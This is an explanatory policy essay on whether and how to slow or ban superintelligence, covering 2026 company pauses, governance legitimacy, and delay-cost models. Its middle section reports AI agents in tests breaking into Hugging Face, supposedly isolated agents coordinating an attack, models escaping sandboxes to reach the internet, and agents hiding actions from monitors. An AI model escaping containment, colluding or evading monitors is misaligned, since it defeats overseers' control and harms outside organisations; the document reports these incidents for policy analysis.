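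In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). He wanted the whole industry to change its behaviour, but did not call for a ban. Meta is trying to build superintelligence, so he has an interest in making it sound both close and safe.

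### Objections and replies

**Superintelligence has no agreed definition.** A ban on something undefined may stop harmless work or nothing at all, as the Act's wording shows. Supporters can reply that other laws work despite vague terms. Since 1986 American law has treated drugs that are "substantially similar" to certain banned ones as illegal, and courts have generally upheld this, though experts often disagree about particular drugs. Legislators could also combine a broad definition with a numerical limit, as the Act does for its moratorium. This answer is adequate for a regulator that has good tests and can grant exemptions, but less so for a law that could send someone to prison for 20 years.

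**Foreign rivals would carry on.** Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Epoch estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If an American moratorium lasted a year and China continued at the same speed, China would be five months ahead when it ended.

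The calculation probably overstates the loss, because Chinese companies learn from American models and depend partly on American chip designs. The Act also directs the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls. Winning the race is worth little if the winner cannot control the superintelligence, but a government that thinks it can control it, or fears that its rival thinks so, will still want to be first. The objection is strong against a long halt in one country but much weaker against a treaty that includes both the United States and China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took nearly this position when he told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" than the Act was necessary, having earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

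**People would lose the benefits.** Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Somebody might use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine against all such viruses. The article also mentions the threats of asteroids, climate change and supply chain collapse.

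Aguirre answers that tool AI can do most of this work. AlphaFold, for example, helps vaccine designers but cannot run a company. This answer is fairly good for problems that people can state clearly, such as predicting the shape of a protein. It is weaker when the hard part is working out what to try next, which is where a more general system would help most. A technology that is more likely to help than to harm can also still be too dangerous if the harm is permanent and the help would have come later anyway. The moratorium is harder to defend against this objection than the ban, because it would immediately delay useful models, while the ban applies to a system that nobody is known to have built.

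**Enforcement would concentrate power.** Someone would have to register the chips, inspect the data centres and decide which companies get charters. A government could use these powers to favour its friends or monitor its critics. The moratorium would also protect established companies, since they could keep selling models they had already released while a new competitor could not train one of the same size.

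Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks power would be more concentrated without a ban. He told followers in September that if companies succeeded in controlling superintelligence, a "tiny handful of people" would command it. Registering a few thousand large data centres is also much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags. But if efficiency gains made dangerous AI possible on a desktop computer, enforcing the ban would require searching people's homes.

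**Resilience is a better aim.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adapt slowly. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will leave people behind. They focus instead on power over the world, which people can withhold from even a very capable system. They oppose policies meant to keep AI in few hands because such policies are hard to enforce and fragile, since society will have had no practice in coping when somebody breaks the restriction. They would rather strengthen defences that limit harm whatever its source, such as secure software and screening of DNA orders, and help people detect failures early.

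Their argument is persuasive for most misuse of existing AI. A phishing email is just as dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it, and better email security stops both. But resilience means recovering from failures, so it cannot help with a failure that leaves nobody able to recover. Defences may also come too late, as Buterin acknowledged.

A government can pursue both resilience and a ban, though it may have to choose if its money and attention are limited. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence soon. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that it would stop being one if companies developed and deployed a much stronger, fully general AI in the near future. They disagreed mainly about whether that will happen. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a ban limited to true superintelligence would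 have little effect for a long time, but a moratorium starting at 10²⁵ operations would immediately hold back useful technology. If Kokotajlo is right, the defences needed for resilience will not be ready before superintelligence arrives.

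## The 2026 slowdowns and who should decide

None of the bills to ban superintelligence became law in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, slowed parts of their work. Each company chose what to stop and for how long. By the end of the year, the heads of both companies were saying that they should not make such choices alone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That month OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little human direction). The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

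OpenAI then paused for the first time. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed computer system meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's "Path to Astra", the pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and lasted two weeks. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

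Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it told teams of agents to try to escape. They reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. So the pause did some good, though outsiders could not tell how much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that two safety groups,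 METR and Redwood Research, had earlier found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

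| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
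| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

These pauses were short even by the standards of AI. If abilities double every four months, a complete halt forgoes about 6 per cent growth over 11 days and about 27 per cent over six weeks. Neither company halted completely. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

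The slowdowns did not bind competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it, however good their reasons.

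### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had long presented Anthropic as a company that could build AI carefully and push others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that this was no longer enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misdirected agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

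He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He considered current models good subjects for study, and wrote that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two, they could use it to reduce the risk greatly. He suggested that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

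The sequel of 30 November has more detail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes people can build AI safely. But he proposes five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out and which would apply only to the leading developers:

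- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
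- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop the training or use of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei names no levels.

The first principle goes further than Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, which focused on testing models before release and used aircraft certification as the example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An inspection before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it while OpenAI was still testing them.

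Anthropic also changed its position on state law. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting a federal law replace state rules on the safety functions that the federal law covered. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules.

### What a waiting period would buy

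Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, both well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

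The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do as much as they would in 45 days with the new one, so they lose only 15 days by waiting. These losses add up over several generations of models. The 126-day estimate depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it, but the reasoning would hold under most forecasts in which each model is a moderate improvement on the last. If one model were a far larger improvement, the wait would matter much more.

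Waiting also shortens the American lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months most of the time. If only American companies waited, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. He would offset this by tightening export controls on chips and cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Critics who want a ban think he should go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Casar, co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, replying that "laws are better" than blog posts.

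### A voluntary accord and no licences

The American government chose voluntary commitments over laws. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. No court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

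A promise like this can still be useful. It gives employees something to hold their company to, and a company that breaks it may lose customers. But Amodei, who signed the accord and welcomed it, says a single company could endanger the public by breaking its promise. If each of the six independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promises, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

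Trump has refused to go further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before release, and that he argues strict rules would slow the United States down and let China catch up. Licensing would make a company wait for approval of its model, while the accord lets it go ahead unless it decides to stop. That difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in AI.

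### Competence and legitimacy

One reason to give somebody the power to decide is competence, which means they are likely to decide well. A separate reason is legitimacy, which means they have the right to decide, even if they decide badly. For example, a surgeon knows far more than the patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it.

When a decision affects many people, the usual principle of legitimacy is that everyone affected should have a say. Medieval lawyers took a version of this from Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970. The principle is attractive for decisions about superintelligence because the technology could harm everyone and nobody can opt out.

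Applied strictly, though, the principle would give almost everybody a say in almost every decision. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that people can't know who will be affected until they know what the decision is, and the decision depends on who votes. He concluded that anyone who might be affected would need a vote, which in practice means the whole world. Some philosophers would give a say only to people bound by the law in question. An American ban would bind mainly people and companies in the United States, so on this view a farmer in Kenya would have no claim to a vote, although a superintelligence built in California might kill him. Others, such as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. This would give the farmer some influence, but someone would first have to measure how much each person has at stake.

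About 155 million people, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's population, voted in the American presidential election of 2024. The other 98 per cent include people AI might cure of malaria and people it might put out of work, so nobody can assume they would all vote for restraint.

Future generations can't vote. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for them, but the commissioner has no veto. An advocate would also have to guess what they want. They would want to exist, which favours caution, but they would also want the medicines that AI might discover. People alive today disagree for similar reasons. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with such a disease now may reasonably want less delay than a healthy 20-year-old.

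One partial answer is to prefer decisions that later people can change. The next generation can end a moratorium, but it can't undo the release of a superintelligence that has escaped control. However, this reasoning leaves out the people who die during the moratorium when AI might have saved them.

### Developers

The companies have the strongest claim to technical knowledge because they know what their models did in training. They can also stop a run within hours, while a legislature needs months. When a model reached the internet in September, nobody outside OpenAI could have reacted as quickly.

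Their claim to legitimacy is weak. Nobody elected them, and Amodei told CBS News in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). They also profit if they decide to continue. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion.

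Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself while its chief executive was recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a developer that believes in restraint will do less on its own than it thinks the public needs.

Investors may punish caution less than developers fear. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because the price had been unsteady since trading began and one day's movement can have many causes. Investors may also have assumed that the delay would be short.

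Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that people could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice in time. The complaint is fair, because whoever makes such a promise also judges whether its condition has been met, and has strong reasons to keep believing that it hasn't.

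### Scientific experts

Independent scientists know nearly as much as the developers and have less to gain. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that the company's own staff had missed, which is a good reason to give outsiders access. People who can't understand a technical report can still trust a scientist who owns no shares in the company.

But experts can only judge what they see. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies to fix this. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has yet given such evaluators as much access as an employee has, since companies also want to protect their trade secrets. The public sees even less; for example, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's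 November report.

Legitimacy is the harder problem. An expert may be able to estimate that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but cannot determine from expertise alone whether that risk is acceptable. Experts may also have different preferences from the public. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. This gap may exist partly because experts know more about AI and partly because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make it their career.

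### National governments

Only governments can force every company in a country to stop, and only they can lawfully combine company secrets with intelligence about foreign programmes. Elected governments also have a better claim to legitimacy than any company, because voters can remove them.

Governments are less competent in other ways. Companies can pay researchers far more than a government agency can, and a government that depends on the companies for evidence may end up agreeing with them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wants to control AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would be in charge of it. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves, which has happened in other industries. Amodei's proposed exemption for small companies would protect newcomers while they are small, but they would face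 the full cost of the rules just as they became serious rivals.

The accord shows that an elected government with the power to impose rules considered doing so and chose not to. People who think the danger is grave can call this decision incompetent. It is harder to call it illegitimate, at least towards Americans, because Trump won an election and has argued openly for light regulation. Foreigners had no vote in that election but would share the consequences.

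### Publics

Ordinary people have the best claim to decide which risks are worth taking, since they will bear them. Altman now says something similar. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman's view that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, but he did not explain how society would decide.

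Polls are the cheapest way to ask the public, and campaigners have commissioned several. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed Americans in 2025. ControlAI, a British group that wants a ban, hired the polling company YouGov the same year. On the other side, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with staying ahead of China, worked with Gallup. Pew has no stake in the outcome, and neither do the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two British research bodies that ran a joint survey, although the Ada Lovelace Institute often argues for stronger regulation.

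| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
| ControlAI and YouGov, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
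| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Whether the government will regulate AI too little or too much | 58% worried more about too little, 21% about too much |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, 2024 | 3,513 British residents | Whether governments or regulators should be able to stop a seriously harmful AI product | 88% thought it important |

The sponsors' interests do not seem to explain much of the poll results. The strongest support for going slowly came from a poll sponsored by a think tank that wants the United States to win the AI race, and its question mentioned a drawback, which usually lowers support. Across the polls, large majorities in both countries want more control over AI than companies would exercise on their own.

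The polls are much weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's 64 per cent includes people who would allow superintelligence once it was safe, so it can't show how many want a permanent prohibition. When asked about outlawing AI "smarter than humans", some people may picture a killer robot and others a good calculator. Neither Pew nor the two British institutes asked about superintelligence in these questions. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of only about two points, so wording can easily matter more than sample size. All five polls also took place before the attack on Hugging Face.

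A citizens' assembly deals with the problem of hasty answers. Organisers choose people by lot, give them time to question experts on different sides, and ask for recommendations. The Cambridge review board of 1976 worked in a similar way, except that the city appointed its members. Three recent panels have discussed AI:

- During the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people for several days. They recommended a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members.
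- Belgium's government invited 60 people to meet over three weekends in early 2024. They welcomed AI as a powerful tool but wanted human beings to make the final decisions.
- In 2023 Meta paid for a forum that researchers at Stanford University designed, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, and their opinion of AI generally improved.

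Larger panels tend to represent the public better. If 60 per cent of a population favours a proposal, a random group of 11 will have a majority against it about a quarter of the time. With 60 people, that happens less than a tenth of the time. Whoever commissions the panel also chooses the subject. Meta asked about chatbots, and none of the three panels was asked to decide whether companies may build superintelligence. The Cambridge board advised a council that was about to vote, which gave its members more reason to study the details.

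Elections are the only way a public can force a change. But people vote on prices, immigration and much else, so the Democrats' victory in November 2026 doesn't show what voters think about any particular rule for AI.

### An international body

An international body comes closest to including everyone affected. The Toda Peace Institute, in *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects that Amodei's plan starts with democracies even though the risks he describes would extend beyond them. It recommends that the United Nations begin work on verification, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set testing standards. A body with wider membership than any alliance would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

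Its legitimacy would still be imperfect. Many governments do not represent their people. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would count as much as India, with 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give India and China over a third of the total, which the United States would probably not accept. A permanent veto for the great powers would revive the dispute that helped defeat the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.

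No such body has the staff, inspectors or access it would need to do the job competently. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, over American objections, but the panel can only advise. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised the agreement. The channel is far from a joint power to stop anything, but it involves the two countries without which an international ban would mean little.

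### Dividing the decision

None of the five is both competent and legitimate enough to decide everything, but they don't all have to answer the same question. In aviation, legislators decide in general terms how safe flying must be, engineers at a public agency work out the tests, manufacturers supply the evidence, and treaties let one country rely on another's certificates. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft they consider unsafe, and so can the airline that operates it.

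Amodei's proposals would give AI much of this structure. The main gap is that he would let a qualified agency set the levels of capability. Elected representatives should decide how much risk to accept, perhaps with advice from an assembly, and the agency could then decide which test results correspond to that risk. Aviation regulators also had decades of crashes to learn from, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, whereas an AI agency might have to get its most important decision right the first time.

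Requiring several approvals makes a disastrous mistake less likely, but it also blocks more safe models. Suppose four bodies must all agree before a model goes ahead, and each wrongly approves a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a dangerous model gets through only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴), but about 34 per cent of safe models are blocked (1 − 0.9⁴). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a disaster is than blocking a safe model.

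But the bodies would not really be independent if they all read the same report from the developer. If a misleading report fooled all four whenever it fooled one, the dangerous model would get through 20 per cent of the time, as if a single body had judged it. Requiring four signatures therefore gives much less protection than it appears to unless at least one body can collect its own evidence inside the company.

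## How much delay is worth: Bostrom's calculation and economic models

Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has to weigh the people who will die during the delay against the people a catastrophe would kill. A simple example, which is not a forecast, shows how the comparison works.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and that an unsuccessful one would kill everybody. A year's delay then benefits people now alive only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points. More exactly, waiting is worthwhile if

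p₀ − p₁ > d(1 − p₁)

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe now, p₁ is the chance after a year's wait, and d is the share of people who die during that year. If p₁ is 50 per cent, a cut of 0.38 points is enough, because half of those who died while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
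|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths | 0.38 points |
| Each person it saved would gain 10 years, while a catastrophe would cost the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| Future generations count for nine times as much as everyone now alive | 0.075 points |
| Each year of waiting adds a 0.1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe that kills everyone | 0.85 points |

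Future generations make such a difference because a short delay would do them little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing. The break-even point can't fall below the yearly risk of other catastrophes that superintelligence would have prevented, however much weight future generations get.

McAleese separates state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come all at once, with an event such as the launch of a superintelligence. Delay reduces the step risk but adds to the state risks, and it may also give people time to invent other dangerous technologies. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. If each year of safety research cuts the risk from superintelligence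 by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, waiting is clearly better for humanity's long-run survival. But he got the one-point figure by assuming the risk starts at 50 per cent and researchers need about 50 years to solve the problem, and he calls these estimates very uncertain.

### Counting only the people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a more detailed calculation of this kind. He adopts a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading, because people who don't play are safe, while everyone alive is going to die.

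Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so it does so for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

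Most people who want a delay hope to launch later, when it is safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. In words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and launch at once if it is already lower. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results in its forum version:

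| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18 per cent. The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

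One of Bostrom's simplifications can shorten the best delay by years. He sets the death rate before superintelligence at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average remaining lifetime but is more than three times the actual rate. Most people alive are fairly young and will not die for decades, so his formula puts too many deaths in the first few years. If the death rate is 0.75 per cent and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk at launch drops from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Someone who starts with a risk of 20 per cent should then wait about 11 years rather than eight months. The best delay is probably a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

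Changing other assumptions has smaller effects. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years.

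Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. A pause at that point improves safety more than an equally long one earlier or much later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Letting the launch date depend on safety tests also helps, because developers can go ahead sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

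The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum discussion of the paper, he adds that the person-affecting view is one part of a more complicated ethics, not the view he would endorse overall. These caveats are a fair defence of the calculation, but they also mean that nobody should quote the 97 per cent as a risk society ought to accept.

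An impersonal calculation, which counts future people too, can still favour taking some risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching against other threats to civilisation that build up while launch is delayed. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Sharing safety techniques with selfish developers may therefore not always reduce the total risk, because a technique that makes a launch less dangerous can also lead them to launch earlier.

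### When extra wealth is worth a risk of extinction

Longer lives are only part of what people hope to get from AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a proportion g for every year it runs, but carries a chance δ of killing everyone in each of those years. Society should keep running it as long as

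δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption c. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, society should run the AI until people have become rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2 per cent, it should never start, because v is already above 5. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

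How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount. With γ at 1, Jones's society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

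In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Jones works out the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only makes people richer and then if it also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
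| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, better medicine justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extra wealth has diminishing returns, but a lower risk of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so a death rate of 1 per cent makes a life worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years, and a 25 per cent risk of losing those 67 years cancels out the gain. Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are much higher, mainly because he assumes a far larger improvement in medicine.

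Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the risk of extinction that Jones's society would accept. If AI does not affect death rates, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. It rises because Jones adds up everybody's well-being, and longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time. Many people who care about future generations would reject that reasoning, because they want humanity to survive and don't think a larger population would make up for a 91 per cent chance of extinction.

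Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people consider the first worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His model doesn't let society wait for safety to improve. In 2024, Houlden extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding the option of pausing. In August 2025, a correction to an error in the original computer code showed that a pause was best in some cases.

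### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that society should sometimes adopt a more promising technology more slowly, even if nobody is especially afraid of risk. In their model, the economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and newspapers, and each can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, a school system that relies on chatbots may be unable to give them up even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

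A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains now. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The square brackets contain the total future loss, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's benefits. These two losses grow at rates gₒ and gₙ respectively, and society discounts the future at rate ρ.

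Faster growth increases the loss because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. If ρ is 5 per cent, net damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of about 33 units when it grows by 2 per cent a year (1/0.03), and 100 units when it grows by 4 per cent (1/0.01). But postponing adoption by a year still means losing only that year's gain. So the more the technology will eventually be able to do, the more it is worth waiting to find out whether it is safe.

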